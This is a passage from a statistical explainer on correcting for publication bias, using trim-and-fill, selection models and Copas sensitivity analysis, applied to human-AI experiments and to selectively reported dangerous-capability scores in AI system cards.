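5. Measure all six distances again from the new centre. $T$ is now 17 and $L_0$ is 2.4, which rounds to 2. The count has not changed, so the trimming stops.
6. Put the trimmed trials back and add a mirror image of each on the other side of 0.319, with the same standard error. The mirror images of 0.65 and 0.80 are -0.01 and -0.16. Pooling all eight trials gives 0.319.

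Trim-and-fill filled in two of the three missing trials and removed about two-thirds of the bias. The trials it added resemble the actual missing ones, which had effects of -0.05 and -0.20.

Shi and Lin illustrate the procedure with 26 trials of antibiotics given to prevent wound infection after appendix surgery. The procedure added eight trials, and the estimated reduction in the odds of infection fell from 60% to 55%. The conclusion that antibiotics help holds with or without the correction.

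Critics' two main complaints are that trim-and-fill adds studies when none are missing and that its formulas for the number of missing studies often disagree. The method responds to any imbalance, including one due to chance, as *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* (2025) notes from earlier simulations. Software makes this worse, because most programs by default use Egger's regression to choose which side to search for missing studies, and so search wherever chance has left a gap. Shi and Lin applied the method to 29,932 Cochrane meta-analyses, and the formula $L_0$ indicated at least one missing study in 62% of them. Nobody knows how many of those studies exist. For 12 trials of magnesium, $L_0$ alternated between 4 and 5 missing trials without settling, while the two alternative formulas gave 2 and 11.

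The other complaint about trim-and-fill is that it corrects too little when many results are missing. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2014), in *Trim-and-Fill is Full of It (bias)*, simulated large meta-analyses in which only significant results were visible. The corrected estimates remained far too high, especially when the true effect was small or zero. They first attributed this to a mismatch between the simulation, which selected results by p-value, and trim-and-fill's assumption that the smallest effects go unpublished. But when they simulated selection that matched the assumption, the method still worked well only when few studies were missing. The three had an interest in promoting a rival method, p-curve, which they reported was accurate in the same simulations, but they published their code.

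### Experiments on people working with AI

In AI research, funnel plots and trim-and-fill are well suited to experiments on whether people do a task better with an AI system's help. Many academic groups have run such experiments, and they publish in journals that may prefer striking results. The standard errors depend largely on the number of participants, as in medical trials.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which the researchers call augmentation. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations, so there was no synergy on average.

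In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor in which AI agents search for new papers, extract the results and update the estimates on a schedule. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI, which show nearly the same pattern (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

| | Pooled effect | Egger's test | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
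| 2024, augmentation | 0.64 | p = 0.002 | Not attempted |
| 2024, synergy | -0.23 | p = 0.438 | Not attempted |
| 2026, augmentation | 0.53 | p < 0.001 | None |
| 2026, synergy | -0.35 | p = 0.098 | None |

For augmentation, both analyses found that smaller experiments report larger gains. In 2024 the coefficient on the standard error was 1.96, well above the economists' threshold of 1. The researchers suggested that journals and authors may be more interested in whether AI helps people than in whether the combination beats AI alone. They did not correct the estimate, arguing that correction methods can overshoot. For synergy, they pointed out that any selection would probably favour gains, so it is unlikely to have produced a loss. This argument is stronger than the test result, since a p-value of 0.438 could just reflect low power. The 2026 p-value for synergy, 0.098, would have counted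 as asymmetry under Egger's original threshold of 0.1.

Factors other than selection could also explain the augmentation result. In the 2026 data, people recruited through crowdworking sites gained less from AI than other participants. Crowdworkers are cheap to recruit, so experiments on them are probably larger. If so, larger experiments would show smaller gains even if every experiment had been published. The effects are also very heterogeneous, with sampling error accounting for less than 10% of the variation in each comparison, and Egger's test produces more false positives in such data.

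Trim-and-fill may add no studies even when Egger's test finds clear asymmetry, as happened in 2026, because its formula for $L_0$ uses standard errors only to locate the centre. After that, it uses only the estimates' distances from the centre, regardless of study size. If small experiments report larger gains but the results as a whole are roughly balanced around their mean, Egger's test will find a slope while trim-and-fill adds no studies.

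The same thing happened in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025), which studied how language models affect three kinds of educational outcome. Egger's test was significant for two of the three, and trim-and-fill added no studies to any. The researchers concluded that the asymmetry did not threaten their main findings. Vaccaro and colleagues are more careful, and write that the absence of added studies "cannot fully resolve" the concern. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which left out unpublished work that could have helped resolve it.

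### Scores from a system card

An evaluation in a system card usually has no participants, and its standard error depends mainly on the number of tasks. Evaluations with fewer tasks will tend to have lower scores, because long tasks tend to be harder and developers have fewer of them. Questions that take a minute to answer are easy to write, so a developer can use a thousand of them. A task that would take an expert several days is expensive to build and run. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 on three simulated computer networks.

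Suppose a developer runs ten evaluations of a model's hacking ability and publishes all ten. The numbers are invented.

| Time a skilled person needs per task | Tasks | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,000 | 80% | 1.3 points |
| 2 minutes | 600 | 75% | 1.8 |
| 5 minutes | 400 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 10 minutes | 250 | 64% | 3.0 |
| 20 minutes | 150 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 50% | 5.0 |
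| 2 hours | 60 | 45% | 6.4 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 8 hours | 25 | 24% | 8.5 |
| 20 hours | 15 | 20% | 10.3 |

No evaluations are missing here, but the funnel plot leans heavily to the left because the evaluations differ in difficulty. Egger's intercept is -7.3, with a p-value far below 0.001, which would indicate severe selection by the economists' rule of thumb. Trim-and-fill, with random-effects pooling, adds two evaluations on the right-hand side, with scores of 99% and an impossible 103%, and raises the average from 55% to 61%.

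An analyst could easily believe this false alarm, because developers have a reason to hide high scores on dangerous abilities, and high scores are what seem to be missing. The plot would look the same if the developer had also run several more sets of long tasks, got high scores on them and withheld those results.

Difficulty can also conceal selection. Developers want high scores in programming. If a developer dropped its low scores on small sets of tasks, the average of its remaining scores on small sets would rise. This would offset the effect of difficulty and make the funnel more symmetrical.

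One remedy is to compare only evaluations of similar difficulty. Sterne and colleagues show that pooling three subgroups of trials can produce a lopsided plot even when each subgroup's funnel is symmetrical. But splitting ten evaluations by difficulty leaves two or three in each group, far below the minimum of ten, and system cards often have fewer than ten to begin with. For example, Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier models covered six chemical and biological tests.

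The standard error of a share also depends on the share itself. With 50 tasks, it is 7.1 points at a score of 50% and 4.2 points at 10%, so an evaluation that is too hard for the model looks more precise than one of medium difficulty. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero, which would give that evaluation infinite weight in the common-value formula. An analyst can avoid this by transforming the scores or using a different formula for the standard error, but the link between task count and difficulty remains.

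Contours on a funnel plot do not help much either. They mark where a result would differ significantly from zero, but developers do not decide whether to publish a hacking score on that basis. An analyst could instead use the nearest equivalent, a hazard threshold, and shade the area where a score would be clearly above it. This would require a published threshold for each test, on a common scale, which developers rarely provide.

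Funnel methods also assume that large studies are published regardless of their results. This is plausible for a clinical trial with thousands of patients, which is hard to hide, but a developer can withhold the result of a thousand-question test as easily as the result of a fifteen-task test.

A funnel plot is even less useful if a developer runs one test on many model variants and publishes the best score. Every variant is tested on the same number of tasks, so the standard errors are nearly equal, and the points would lie along an almost horizontal line even if all the scores were public. Sterne and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry in that situation.

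Funnel plots and trim-and-fill would be more useful if many organisations measured the same model on the same kind of task with different sample sizes. Difficulty would then be constant, so a slope would more strongly suggest selective publication. Such data are scarce, since usually only one party has reported a given model's score on a given benchmark. The methods might also suit human uplift trials, which have participants and resemble the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but an analyst would need at least ten trials on the same danger.

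## How do Hedges-type selection models correct for unpublished results?

A selection model starts from an explicit assumption about how results come to be published, whereas funnel plots and trim-and-fill infer missing results from a pattern that can have many other causes. The model combines a distribution of all results, published or not, with a selection function, which gives the probability of publication for each possible result. The analyst fits both parts together to the published results, so the estimated average accounts for selection.

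### The weighted density

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 evaluations and gets 300 high scores and 700 low ones. It publishes all 700 low scores but only 120 (40%) of the high ones. High scores are then 30% of all results but about 15% of the published ones. Multiplying each group's share of all results by its chance of publication gives 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 for high scores and 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for low ones. Dividing both by their total, 0.82, gives the published shares, which add up to 1.

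The same rule works for results on a continuous scale. Write $f(y)$ for the density of all results and $w(y)$ for the selection function. The density of published results is then

$$g(y) = \frac{f(y)\,w(y)}{\int f(u)\,w(u)\,du}.$$

The denominator is the share of all results that the developer or journal publishes. Doubling $w$ everywhere doubles both the numerator and the denominator, leaving the fraction unchanged, so we can estimate only relative chances of publication from published results. Analysts therefore set $w$ to 1 for one group of results, usually the favoured one, and estimate $w$ for the other groups relative to it.

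Analysts usually estimate the unknown parameters of $f$ and $w$ by maximum likelihood. For a set of trial values, they calculate $g$ for each published result and multiply these densities together to get the likelihood. A computer then searches for the values that make the likelihood largest. Ordinary meta-analysis can be done the same way with $f$ in place of $g$, so the correction comes entirely from the selection function and the denominator.

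Suppose a drug trial finds an effect of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, in a literature that publishes only significant positive results. A trial of that size must find an effect of at least 0.39 to be published. Published trials of that size would average 0.52 if the true effect were 0.30, and 0.48 if it were 0.10. A result of 0.50 is compatible with either, so the model lowers its estimate of the true effect. But a single such trial provides very little evidence about which of the two is right.

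### From one parameter to three

*Estimation of Effect Size under Nonrandom Sampling* (Hedges, 1984) introduced the first model of this kind. It assumes that readers see only significant results and that all studies share one true effect, which is then the only parameter to estimate. For the six published drug trials in the funnel-plot example, this method, with selection on significant positive results, gives an effect of 0.21, compared with 0.36 before correction and a true value of 0.30. The correction goes too far, but the standard error also grows from 0.06 to 0.11, so the true value is within one standard error of the estimate.

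Both assumptions are usually wrong. *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem* (Iyengar and Greenhouse, 1988) relaxed the first by allowing some insignificant results to be published, with a relative chance of publication that the analyst estimates from the data. It tried a constant chance and one that rises as a result gets closer to significance, and suggested comparing several such functions to see how much the conclusions change. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) relaxed the second by using the random-effects model, in which true effects vary between studies. Its selection function is a step function of the p-value. *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size in the Presence of Publication Bias* (Vevea and Hedges, 1995) let the average effect depend on characteristics of the studies.

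A step function is flat between cutoffs and jumps at each one. For example,

$$w(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \le 0.025 \\ \omega_1 & \text{if } 0.025 < p \le 0.05 \\ \omega_2 & \text{if } p > 0.05. \end{cases}$$

The p-values here are one-sided, so a large positive effect has a p-value near 0 and a large negative effect has one near 1. A one-sided p-value of 0.025 corresponds to a z-statistic of 1.96. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges' Publication Bias Model* (Moss, 2019) recommends these two cutoffs because researchers report both one-sided and two-sided tests. With enough steps, the function can approximate any selection function that never rises with the p-value.

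The most common version has a single cutoff at 0.025 and so three parameters: the mean true effect $\mu$, its standard deviation $\tau$, and the relative chance $\omega$ that an insignificant result is published. The density of a published result $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$ is

$$g(y_i) = \frac{w(y_i)\, f(y_i)}{P_i + \omega\,(1 - P_i)},$$

where $f$ is a normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2 + s_i^2$, and $P_i$ is the probability that a study of that size gets a significant positive result. The estimate of $\omega$ comes from a comparison of counts. If a normal distribution with the fitted mean and spread implies forty insignificant results for every sixty significant ones, and journals have published only ten, then $\omega$ is about a quarter. In a sample output that the American Institutes for Research's *How to Read Step-Function Selection Model Results* (2025) explains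 for beginners, $\omega$ is 0.55, so results short of significance are a little over half as likely to appear.

*Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (McShane, Böckenholt and Hansen, 2016) argues that models of behavioural research need at least these three parameters, because insignificant results do get published in that field and true effects vary even between close copies of an experiment. When 36 laboratories ran the same experiments with identical materials, real differences between laboratories made up an average of 40% of the variation in results for the nonzero effects. When true effects vary, a model without $\tau$ overestimates their mean, because it attributes the excess in published results to luck alone, although selection also favours studies whose true effects are larger than average.

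Maier and colleagues show that such a model can detect selection that a funnel plot misses. A funnel plot can stay symmetrical if journals favour significant results in both directions. They reanalysed studies of whether people perform better when paired with someone of the same race, in which Egger's regression had found little asymmetry. A step-function model estimated that insignificant results were 19% as likely to be published as significant positive ones, and it lowered the average correlation from 0.07 to 0.04, no longer distinguishable from zero. The model also produced no false positives in the 28 sets of registered replication reports, whereas Egger's regression flagged nine. None of the 75 meta-analyses that Maier and colleagues sampled from three leading medical journals used a selection model.

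Selection models can be difficult to fit reliably. Van Aert and van Assen (2026), in *Correcting for publication bias in a meta-analysis with the p-uniform\* method*, applied the three-parameter model to 25 experiments on whether holding a heavy object makes people judge a matter to be more important. The correction reduced the average effect from 0.57 to 0.25. Two standard software packages agreed on this estimate but gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.22 to 0.29 and 0.06 to 0.45. Only four of the 25 results were statistically insignificant, so the data provide little information about $\omega$, and the narrow interval is hard to believe.

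### Two routes to the selection function

The three-parameter model assumes that true effects are normally distributed. If the real distribution has another shape, the difference can appear in the estimates as selection. Andrews and Kasy proved that there are two ways to identify the selection function from data without assuming that shape.

One method uses replications to estimate how selectively a developer publishes. Suppose outsiders repeat every published evaluation on the same model with fresh tasks of the same kind, and sort the scores into high and low. If the developer published every result, pairs that go from high to low would be as common as pairs that go from low to high, since the order of the two tests is arbitrary. If an analyst instead finds 40 high-to-low pairs for every 100 low-to-high pairs, the developer must have been 0.4 times as likely to publish a high score as a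 low one. In general, the number of pairs that go from $a$ to $b$, divided by the number that go from $b$ to $a$, estimates $w(a)/w(b)$, the ratio of the two scores' publication probabilities.

Using replications to estimate selection requires each replication to follow the same protocol on the same population as the original, and to be published whatever it shows. The method fails if outsiders publish a replication only when it debunks the original. In AI evaluation, it would also fail if outsiders put less effort into elicitation than the developer, because their scores would be lower for a reason unrelated to selection.

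The other route needs only the published results. Without selection, results from small studies should look like results from large studies with extra noise added. The method estimates $w$ from departures from this pattern, such as a scarcity of small-study results between -1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. Its main assumptions are that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error, that the chance of publication depends on the z-statistic (study size may also matter, but only as a separate factor), and that standard errors vary over a continuous range.

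Andrews and Kasy could use both routes for experimental economics and psychology, and the results were similar. That is reassuring, because the replication route doesn't assume that study size is unrelated to effect size or that standard errors follow a particular pattern. For studies of minimum wages, they could use only the second route. They estimated that significant findings of job losses were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant findings.

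AI evaluations break two of the conditions for the second route. First, the true score is related to the standard error, so this route would also find strong selection in the ten hacking evaluations from the funnel-plot example, although none is missing. Second, a hazard threshold is a fixed score. A developer worried about a score of 35% will worry whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000, but that score gives very different z-statistics in the two cases.

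Selection can also be estimated from a sharp publication threshold. The density of all results should be smooth, so if the probability of publication drops from 100% to 40% at a score of 35%, the number of published scores just above 35% should be 40% of the number just below it. Andrews and Kasy show that such a jump identifies a step function for the probability of publication, up to scale. But an analyst would need to know where the threshold is and have dozens of scores close to it. Scores on a 50-task test also come only in steps of two percentage points, which makes it harder to compare results just above and below the threshold.

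### A hazard threshold in place of p = 0.05

The model itself adapts easily to a threshold on the score. The analyst replaces the p-value cutoff with the threshold $c$, and lets $\omega$ be the relative chance of publishing a score above it. Suppose a model's true success rate on dangerous tasks averages 30% across many evaluations of 50 tasks each. The developer publishes every score up to 35%, and publishes a score above 35% with probability 0.4. The weighted density gives the average published score as

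$$m = \mu - \frac{(1-\omega)\,S\,\varphi(a)}{1-(1-\omega)\,(1-\Phi(a))}, \qquad a = \frac{c-\mu}{S}, \qquad S = \sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}.$$

Here $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability, and $S$ is the total spread of scores from both sampling error and real variation. The sampling error of a 50-task test with a true rate of 30% is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50}$, or about 6.5 percentage points. In the first of two cases, every evaluation has a true rate of exactly 30%. In the second, true rates vary between evaluations with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

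| | Same true rate everywhere | True rates vary by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Total spread $S$ | 6.5 points | 16.3 points |
| Distance to threshold, $a$ | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Share of scores above 35% | 22% | 38% |
| Share of all scores published | 87% | 77% |
| Average published score | 28.7% | 25.2% |

In the first case, the developer suppresses only lucky scores, and the published average is 1.3 points too low. In the second, it is 4.8 points too low, because most of the scores above 35% come from evaluations on which the model really is better than average. Scores above 35% have a mean of 46% and the rest have a mean of 20%, so removing 60% of the high scores lowers the average much more than removing only lucky ones.

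Larger tests nearly eliminate the error from suppressing scores that are high by chance, but not the error that arises when true rates vary. With 500 tasks per evaluation, the first error shrinks to 0.03 points, because a model with a true rate of 30% almost never scores above 35%. The second is still 4.4 points, so an analyst who averaged the published scores would underestimate the danger by about a seventh, even if each score were very precise.

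The distinction also affects what the analyst should correct. Andrews and Kasy derive corrections for a single published result when the selection function is known. Their method finds the true value at which the published result would be the median of published results. For a published score of 30% on 50 tasks under the rule above, it gives about 31%. So the score is a good measurement of the model's ability on that test. But the developer was more willing to report that test, and the tests it left out may show more dangerous abilities.

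A step function only approximates real publication decisions. If staff decide case by case whether a score is alarming, the chance of publication declines gradually. An analyst who puts the step in the wrong place will also misjudge which scores are underrepresented. Results that cluster around the cutoffs cause another problem, and developers could easily create such clusters by reporting scores just under a threshold. Moss tried the model on eleven results, of which five lay at the cutoff for p = 0.025, five at the cutoff for p = 0.05, and one at -1, and the software failed to find an estimate. When Moss moved the last result from -1 to 0, the software returned a mean of -1.8, although no result was negative.

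### Why five results settle so little

A risk analyst with one system card may have only a handful of scores for a given danger. Suppose the developer in the example publishes five, each from 50 tasks: 4%, 16%, 22%, 34% and 50%. Their average is 25.2%, and one is above the threshold. This sample is about as typical as any the developer's rule could produce.

The table covers five fixed values for the relative chance of publishing a high score. For each, it shows the average and spread of true rates that best fit the scores, and compares the likelihood of that fit with the highest likelihood from any combination of the three quantities.

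| Assumed relative chance of publishing a score above 35% | Best-fitting average true rate | Best-fitting spread of true rates | Likelihood, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 13 points | 0.5 |
| 1 (no selection) | 25% | 14 points | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 16 points | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 19 points | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 55% | 22 points | 0.4 |

All five rows are compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval keeps every average whose relative likelihood is above 0.15 when the spread and the relative chance of publication take their best-fitting values. Here it runs from about 8% to about 94%, most of the possible range. The most likely value happens to be right because the invented sample was so typical, but an analyst couldn't know that.

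The likelihood is nearly flat because the parameters can compensate for each other. A model with a high average, a wide spread and severe selection produces mostly scores below 35% and an occasional one above it, and so does a model with a low average and no selection. The two differ mainly in the shape of the distribution on each side of the threshold, which five points are too few to estimate.

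If the highest score had been 30% instead of 50%, all five scores would lie below the threshold, and the interval would have no upper end. An average of 100% with every high score suppressed would fit the data about 90% as well as the best explanation. Van Aert and van Assen advise against using the three-parameter model on data that lie entirely on one side of the cutoff. One of the two packages they tested cannot fit the model when every result is significant, and the other sets $\omega$ to 0.01, a figure with no basis in the data. The same problem arises with a system card in which every test falls below its threshold, which is the kind readers would most like to check.

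Moss proves that any method that produces valid confidence intervals for step-function models must, for some data, produce an infinitely wide one, though this becomes rarer with more data. Statisticians recommend at least 10 to 15 results in each p-value interval when the function has several steps. Kicinski excluded meta-analyses with fewer than 30 estimates because it is not possible to separate selection from heterogeneity in smaller ones. Even above that limit, the estimates can be imprecise. For one set of trials of a local anaesthetic, Kicinski could say only that favourable significant results were between 2.45 and 141 times as likely to be included as others.

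Simulation results are somewhat more encouraging. Van Aert and van Assen found that with ten studies, the three-parameter model's estimates of the mean were close to the true value on average, provided at least one result lay on each side of the cutoff. But they generated their data with the same selection rule that the model assumes, and accuracy on average over thousands of simulated literatures gives an analyst little assurance about an estimate from one system card.

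Knowing which tests have missing scores would help more than a better algorithm. A developer may disclose a test in a system card without giving the score, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4's tests on simulated networks. For each of these tests, the likelihood can then include the probability that its score would go unreported. *Addressing Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2024) builds such a model for medical trials that measured an outcome but did not report it. The analyst supplies the selection function and can vary it.

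Suppose the card in the example mentions two further tests without scores, and the analyst is sure that the developer never hides a low score. Both missing scores must then be above 35%. The best estimate of the average becomes 32%, and the 95% interval narrows to between 17% and 52%, which is still wide but no longer includes averages of 60% or more. The narrower interval depends on the assumption about low scores, since a test could also lack a score because it crashed or because nobody had time to write it up.

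### Pooling results that are related

Combining several models' system cards is the obvious way to get more results. Fifty results would be enough for a three-parameter model if they were independent, which the likelihood assumes by multiplying their densities. But scores from the same model are correlated because a generally capable model does well on many tests. Scores on the same test are also correlated because the models face the same questions, and a few unusually easy ones raise every score.

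If each pair of $n$ related results has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, five results from one model count as about 1.7 independent results. Ten models with five results each, related only within each model, count as about 17, not 50. An analyst who ignores this correlation will report intervals that are too narrow and find selection where there is none. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) describes this general problem for economic studies that report several estimates.

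The simplest way to handle dependent results is to keep one result or one average per AI model, but this leaves only a handful of results. Another way, which discards less data, is to fit the selection model as if the results were independent and then correct the standard errors. *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) does this by grouping related results into clusters, adding up each cluster's influence on the estimate, and calculating the uncertainty from how much these totals vary between clusters. The point estimate stays the same and the confidence interval usually widens.

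Cluster-robust estimators need many clusters. Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression*, note that the best existing versions still produce too many false positives when there are few studies, and propose two new ones to reduce the problem. In AI evaluations, the clusters are the models, or arguably the developers, and only a few developers publish detailed results on dangerous abilities. With a single model, there is only one cluster, so variation between clusters cannot be measured. Grouping by model also ignores the dependence between models that took the same test.

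Adjusting standard errors does not correct for dependence in the selection itself. The weighted density assumes that each result is selected independently. McShane and colleagues doubt this even for psychology, where an article reports several related effects and editors judge them together. A developer might drop a whole chapter on biology because one of its six scores is alarming, which would also remove five ordinary scores. The probability that a score is published then depends on the other scores in its chapter, and a selection function that takes only one score as input cannot represent this.

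Pooling results across developers is also a problem because each developer has its own publication habits, so a single $\omega$ would be an average that may not describe any of them. $\omega$ could also change from one release to the next, as Anthropic's reporting of uplift trials did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Estimating a separate $\omega$ for each developer again leaves only a few results per estimate.

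The normal distribution in $f$ is also questionable for scores. With an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 15 points, it puts about 2% of true rates below zero, and real scores on easy tests cluster near 100%. The model will treat any such irregularity as evidence of selection. *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* allows a more flexible distribution, but estimating it takes more data. The average is also hard to interpret when the tests differ in kind, since 35% on a virology quiz and 35% on simulated break-ins do not indicate the same amount of danger. Putting them on one scale requires independent measurements of the same AI models.

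McShane and colleagues conclude that analysts should use selection models mainly for sensitivity analysis, to see how an estimate changes under a range of assumptions that the data cannot settle. They acknowledge the opposing view that an imperfect correction is better than none, at least for large meta-analyses. With only five scores, their advice is clearly right. The table of likelihoods above can be used as a sensitivity analysis. If an analyst has outside reasons to believe that the developer does not favour high scores and publishes at least a tenth of them, the best estimate of the average lies between 25% and 40%. The Copas model, in which publication depends separately on a study's result and its standard error, has the same weakness, and statisticians mostly use it for sensitivity analysis too.

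## What does the Copas model do when the selection cannot be estimated?

A few published scores are not enough to estimate how strongly a developer selects which results to publish. The statistician John Copas considers this the usual situation in medicine too. In *Meta-analysis, funnel plots and sensitivity analysis* (2000), Copas and Shi write that correcting for publication bias is "not possible without making untestable assumptions". Andrews and Kasy's methods also need assumptions that the published results cannot confirm, so their proofs don't contradict this. Copas chooses a strength of selection, calculates the estimate it implies, and repeats the calculation for other strengths.

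### The two equations

The first equation is the random-effects model, in which the true effect $\mu_i$ of study $i$ varies around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. The second equation gives each study a propensity for publication, $z_i$, which nobody observes:

$$y_i = \mu_i + s_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad z_i = a + \frac{b}{s_i} + \delta_i.$$

A study is published if $z_i$ is above zero. Both $\varepsilon_i$ and $\delta_i$ are standard normal, with correlation $\rho$. The parameter $a$ sets the general level of publication, and $b$ sets how much a small standard error raises a study's chance of being published. Before the study's result is known, that chance is $\Phi(a + b/s_i)$. Copas adapted this model from the economist James Heckman's work on non-random samples.

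As noted earlier, the average is unbiased if $\rho$ is zero. If $\rho$ is positive, studies with lucky results are more likely to be published. To find the bias, write $u = a + b/s$. A study is published if $\delta$ is greater than $-u$, and the average of a standard normal variable above that cutoff is

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{\varphi(u)}{\Phi(u)},$$

which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio. Because $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have correlation $\rho$, the average $\varepsilon$ among published studies is $\rho\lambda(u)$. Multiplying by the standard error turns this into a bias on the scale of the results:

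$$E[\,y \mid \text{published}, s\,] = \mu + \rho\, s\, \lambda(u).$$

$\rho$ measures how much publication depends on luck, and $s$ measures how far luck can move a result. The ratio $\lambda$ rises as publication becomes more selective, from 0.03 if 99% of studies are published to 0.80 if half are and 1.75 if 10% are. The table shows the bias for drug trials of three sizes, with $a = -0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$.

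| Standard error | Chance of publication | Inverse Mills ratio | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.19 |

Small trials exaggerate more because their results are noisier and because fewer of them are published.

The formula for the bias contains neither $\mu$ nor $\tau$. A 2024 blog post, *Copas selection models*, calls this odd, since one would expect selection to distort small effects more than large ones. It also points out that publication in this model depends on the sampling error, which authors and editors cannot see. They see only the result, which combines that error with the study's true effect.

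In the earlier example of a hazard threshold, most of the bias arose because the developer withheld tests on which the AI model really was better than average. The Copas model leaves out this source of bias. For 50-task tests with a true rate of 30% and half of the results unpublished, the bias it allows for cannot exceed 6.5 × 0.80, or 5.2 percentage points, however much the true rates vary from test to test.

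### Reading the table

An analyst could in principle estimate all five parameters by maximum likelihood, but in practice many combinations of $a$, $b$ and $\rho$ fit the published results about equally well. The analyst therefore fixes $a$ and $b$, estimates $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\rho$, and repeats this for other pairs of $a$ and $b$. The *copas* software (Carpenter, Rücker and Schwarzer, 2009) does this for 400 pairs by default, over a range chosen so that the chance of publishing the least precise study runs from about 0.3 to 1.

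The results form a contour map, with $a$ on one axis, $b$ on the other, and lines joining the pairs that give the same estimate. If the lines are roughly parallel, the software draws a path across them, from weak selection to strong, and prints the estimates along the path in a table. Carpenter and colleagues' example is nine trials that gave phenobarbital to pregnant women to prevent brain bleeds in premature babies. An odds ratio of 0.50 means the drug halved the odds of a bleed, and 1 means it had no effect.

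| Chance of publishing the least precise trial | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Unpublished trials | p-value for remaining asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.76 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.86 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 2 | 0.012 |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.98 | 4 | 0.021 |
| 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 1.02 | 6 | 0.046 |
| 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.15 | 9 | 0.246 |

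The number of unpublished trials is calculated from the chances of publication. A published trial that had a 37% chance of publication represents 0.63/0.37, or 1.7, similar unpublished trials. The last column tests whether the funnel plot is still lopsided after the correction. Carpenter and colleagues treat rows with a p-value above 0.1 as more plausible, and only the last row meets that threshold. Its estimated benefit is small and could be zero. The two largest trials, which were also the better ones, found no benefit.

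That last column narrows a range of estimates to nearly a single answer by assuming that selection caused all the asymmetry. For system cards, this would bring back the main problem with funnel plots, because the procedure would keep adding selection until it had explained a slope that task difficulty alone can produce. An analyst of AI evaluations should therefore ignore the last column and read the rest of the table.

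Carpenter and colleagues report that the software gave a useful summary in about 80% of 157 meta-analyses. In some of the others, the funnel plot was symmetrical and the contours were not parallel, because the data contained almost no information about selection.

An estimate that survives the correction may still be wrong. In *Predictive physiological anticipatory activity preceding seemingly unpredictable stimuli*, Duggan and Tressoldi (2018) pooled 36 results on whether people's bodies react to a randomly chosen picture or sound a few seconds before they see or hear it. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations with and without the Copas correction, and Duggan and Tressoldi concluded that publication bias had not contaminated their findings. A real effect would mean that causes can follow their consequences, so a more likely explanation is a flaw that the model does not cover, such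 as flexible data analysis, which can inflate the results of large and small experiments alike.

### A bound that needs only a count

In 2004 Copas and Jackson replaced the second equation with a much weaker assumption, that large studies are on average at least as likely to be published as small ones. They then worked out the largest possible bias for a given number of unpublished studies. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, restate the result. With $n$ published studies and $m$ unpublished ones, the share published is $p = n/(n+m)$, and

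$$|\text{bias}| \le \frac{\sum 1/\sigma_i}{\sum 1/\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{\varphi\{\Phi^{-1}(p)\}}{p}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{s_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

The first factor is a typical spread of results, with more weight on precise studies. The second is the inverse Mills ratio again. The reason for the formula is easy to see when all studies have the same size. If a developer publishes half of its scores, no selection rule, whether it uses a sharp threshold or a gradual one, can shift the average further than publishing only the lower half. The lower half of a normal distribution has an average 0.80 standard deviations below the centre.

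The 50-task evaluations from the earlier example, whose true rates average 30%, have a spread of 6.5 points from sampling error alone and 16.3 points if those rates also vary. The table gives the bound for a system card with five published evaluations.

| Unpublished evaluations | Share published | Bound, sampling error only | Bound, true rates vary by 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |
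| 2 | 71% | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.2 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 20% | 9.1 | 22.9 |
| 45 | 10% | 11.4 | 28.7 |

When scores vary only through sampling error, the bound for five unpublished evaluations equals the Copas model's bias at $\rho = 1$. The two differ when true rates vary, because the bound allows for the possibility that the developer hid the tests on which the model is actually dangerous. The bound is not much larger than the bias that ordinary selection can produce. The developer in the earlier example published 77% of its scores, which lowered the average by 4.8 points, and the bound for that share is 6.4 points.

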